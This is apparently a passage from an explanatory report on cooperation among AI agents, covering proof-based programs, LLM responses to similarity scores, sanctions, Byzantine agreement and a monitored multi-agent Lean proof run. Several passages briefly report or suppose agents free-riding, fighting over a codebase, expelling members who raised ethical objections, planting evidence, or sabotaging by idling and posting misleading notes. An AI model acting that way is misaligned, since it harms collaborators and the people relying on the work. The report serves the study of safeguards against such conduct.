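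Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed programs that look for proofs about the other program's behaviour. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, this looks circular, since each cooperates only if the other does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the argument that they cooperate:

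1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the formal system can prove it.
3. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
4. There is therefore a proof of P, so both copies find it and cooperate.

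If the other program always defects, no sound system can prove that it will cooperate, so FairBot defects too. Critch extended this result to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that choice. When two copies meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on. After 20 steps on average, one of the simulations cooperates outright, and the others all copy that choice. A program that always defects averages only 1.1 against it, compared with the 2 it could get by cooperating. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that this program and FairBot also cooperate with each other, so the two players don't need to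 agree on a program beforehand.

FairBot comes close to mutually assured team reasoning because it does its part only when it has reason to believe that the other will do the same. But Sugden also requires the other to reason in the same way, and FairBot does not check this. It will cooperate with a program that cooperates unconditionally or to avoid a fine, so it is closer to Sugden's simpler rule, which depends only on what the others will do. IsMeBot does check how its partner reasons, but it rejects partners that reason in the same way if they are written differently.

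*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) links such programs to team reasoning more formally. In its *Kantian program equilibrium*, all players run the same program, and no other shared program would be better for everyone. Istrate defines this for a class of symmetric games and proves that every such equilibrium is also a team-reasoning equilibrium, but that the reverse does not hold. For example, a team might accept a plan in which one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates so that the other can profit from defecting, but a Kantian program has to treat the players alike.

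The players can still take different roles, as in the game with two jobs. In one of Istrate's examples, one player gets 100 and the other 200 if they choose different actions, and each gets at most 10 if they choose the same one. Each player picks 0 or 1 at random and sends the number to the other. Whether the two numbers match determines who gets the better role, so each player gets 150 on average. One honest player is enough to make this fair if the other cannot see her number before choosing his own.

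Nobody can yet prove from a large language model's weights how it will behave. Agents could, however, write short programs to make particular choices for them, as Willis and colleagues had models do. An agent reading its partner's program would need to be sure that the partner would actually run it. Sharing code to reassure honest partners may also help adversaries find weaknesses to attack.

### Signals of similarity

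Agents that can't read each other's code might instead be told how similar they are. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of them switched between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, but never at 100%.

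A score of b could mean that the partner will make the same choice with probability b and otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if b is above one half. This is superrationality rather than team reasoning, since each model still chooses what is best for itself. The models' explanations fit this reading, since almost all mentioned individual payoffs and they rarely mentioned the total for both players.

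A similarity score is useful only if it helps predict what the partner will do. Kundu and colleagues told the models that some scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more when these scores were high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified the scores as meaningless, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

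The models were also poor judges of similarity. On a difficult exam, different models gave such different answers that similarity scores based on how often they agreed led to almost no cooperation. When the models rated their similarity themselves from each other's answers and explanations, they gave much higher scores, and average earnings rose from 2% to 62% of the possible gain. The models benefited from this mistake because their partners made it too, but a defector could have exploited it.

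Suppose a share f of high scores are fake and belong to agents that always defect, while genuine partners always make the same choice as the player. Cooperating is worth 2(1 − f) on average and defecting is worth 1, so the player should ignore the scores if more than half are fake. If genuine partners match her cooperation only 80% of the time, but still match every defection, the limit falls to 37.5%. An adversary who can display any score does not need the long record of good behaviour that repeated play would require. Kundu and colleagues therefore warn against using scores that agents cannot verify.

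Even a genuine score can be misleading. Two agents may answer a questionnaire identically because they run on the same model, yet have conflicting instructions, as the three copies of Claude that fought over one codebase did. Scores based on how agents behaved under similar instructions would be more reliable.

### Sanctions, exclusion and new partners

Contracts did much better than repetition in *CoopEval*'s public goods game, probably because a contract, like punishment in the experiments with people, can fine a free rider without hurting the other contributors.

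Letting agents punish one another may not be enough to keep them cooperating. Agents in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment had that option, yet o1-mini still kept most of its tokens. With a contract, the fine is automatic, so no agent has to decide whether punishing someone is worth it.

Agents could also leave partners who treat them badly. Tewolde and colleagues mention research on games in which a player can stay with her partner or look for another. Leaving protects cooperators only if a defector cannot easily find new victims. Suppose two players who trust each other cooperate and get 2 each, while a defector gets 3 from a partner who trusts him. If he can then leave, take a new name and be trusted at once by a stranger, he can get 3 every round.

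The group could put newcomers through a trial period in which both sides defect and get 1 each. Suppose there is always an 80% chance of another round. With a one-round trial, an agent that betrays its partner gains 1 now and loses 0.8 in expectation, so betrayal is still worthwhile. A two-round trial raises the expected loss to 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, which is enough to deter it. Honest newcomers have to go through the trial too, and it will not stop an adversary that is prepared to wait. Trials may matter more for AI agents than for people, because an operator can easily restart an agent under another name.

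Excluding an agent is the surest way to stop it from doing further harm, if the group excludes the right one. A project that needs eight of its ten members can expel only two. If an adversary plants evidence against an honest member and the others expel it, they can expel only one more, and the adversary is still in the group. Agents may also exclude members for the wrong reasons, as the consultancy teams in Shen et al. did with members who raised ethical objections. A rule that lets the majority expel anyone who won't cooperate would have allowed this, so the group needs a separate test of whether an objection is justified.

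### Agreement when some members lie

Engineers who design computer networks have long planned for machines that send false or contradictory messages. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published the classic analysis, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. In the problem, a leader sends an order to the other members of a group, and some members, possibly including the leader, may be disloyal. All loyal members must follow the same order, and if the leader is loyal, it must be the leader's order. If members cannot sign their messages, a group with f disloyal members needs at least 3f + 1 members in total to guarantee this.

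A group of three agents cannot coordinate reliably if one of them may be lying. Suppose A leads and tells B to merge a change into the shared code, but C tells B that A's order was to wait. B cannot tell whether A gave conflicting orders or C is lying. If B and C always follow A, a dishonest A can get B to merge and C to wait. If B instead acts on what C reports, a dishonest C can override an honest A's order.

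Suppose a group has four members, and A is disloyal and tells B and C to merge but D to wait. B, C and D can tell one another what A said and then follow the majority, so all three merge.

| | Heard from A | Heard from the others | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | merge | merge (from C), wait (from D) | merge |
| **C** | merge | merge (from B), wait (from D) | merge |
| **D** | wait | merge (from B), merge (from C) | merge |

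All three merge. If D is the liar instead and A tells everyone to merge, D may tell B and C that A said to wait. B still hears "merge" from A and C, and C hears it from A and B, so they follow A's order. Larger groups need more rounds of messages. Ten members can cope with three liars, and a hundred with 33. If nobody can forge a signature, even three members can cope with one liar, because C can no longer misreport what A said.

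This method works whether a member is mistaken, selfish or hostile, and loyal members don't have to work out who the liars are. It assures team reasoners that all loyal members will act together. But it assumes that messages arrive, whereas in the electronic mail game they can get lost, and that the number of liars stays within the limit. If each of ten agents is disloyal with an independent probability of 10%, the number stays within the limit about 98.7% of the time. If one malicious instruction can turn all ten at once, having extra members doesn't protect the group.

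Members can also agree on a bad decision. If the leader is wrong, or tells everyone the same lie, the method ensures that all loyal members make the same mistake. A majority can be wrong when only one member has the decisive fact, as in Anthropic's test of group decisions. Members therefore need a way to check what they are told.

### Checking the work

In some tasks, a group can check each contribution without deciding whom to trust. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 of Anthropic's agents took 28.7 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove and checked each proof they submitted, so a mistaken or dishonest agent could not get a false proof accepted, however persuasive its explanation.

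Such a check greatly reduces the number of reliable members a group needs. Suppose 16 agents independently try to prove each of the 60 statements, and each attempt succeeds half the time. The group then proves all 60 about 99.9% of the time, because it needs only one success per statement. The project that needed all ten members failed if any one of them did. The real statements were harder and built on one another, so these figures illustrate only the effect of the check.

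The agents still needed help to coordinate. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. This time, one agent led 999 helpers, and they used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. This setup suited current agents. Anthropic finds that they work well together when they can treat each other like tools, with clear inputs and outputs, but have trouble treating each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

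Anthropic also gave each agent its own virtual machine. When about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. With separate machines, no agent could use up what the others needed, whatever its motives.

Martin reports further safeguards against harmful actions by agents. The agents had no internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. These controls do not depend on whether the agents reason as a team, and they could also help against a group whose members are loyal to one another but harm outsiders.

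The run did not test how well the group would have coped with an adversary, since all the agents ran on the same model and had the same goal. Lean would have rejected a saboteur's false proofs, but it would not have caught a saboteur that claimed tasks and never did them, or that filled the database with misleading notes. Most work, such as choosing a supplier or treating a patient, has no check as reliable as Lean.
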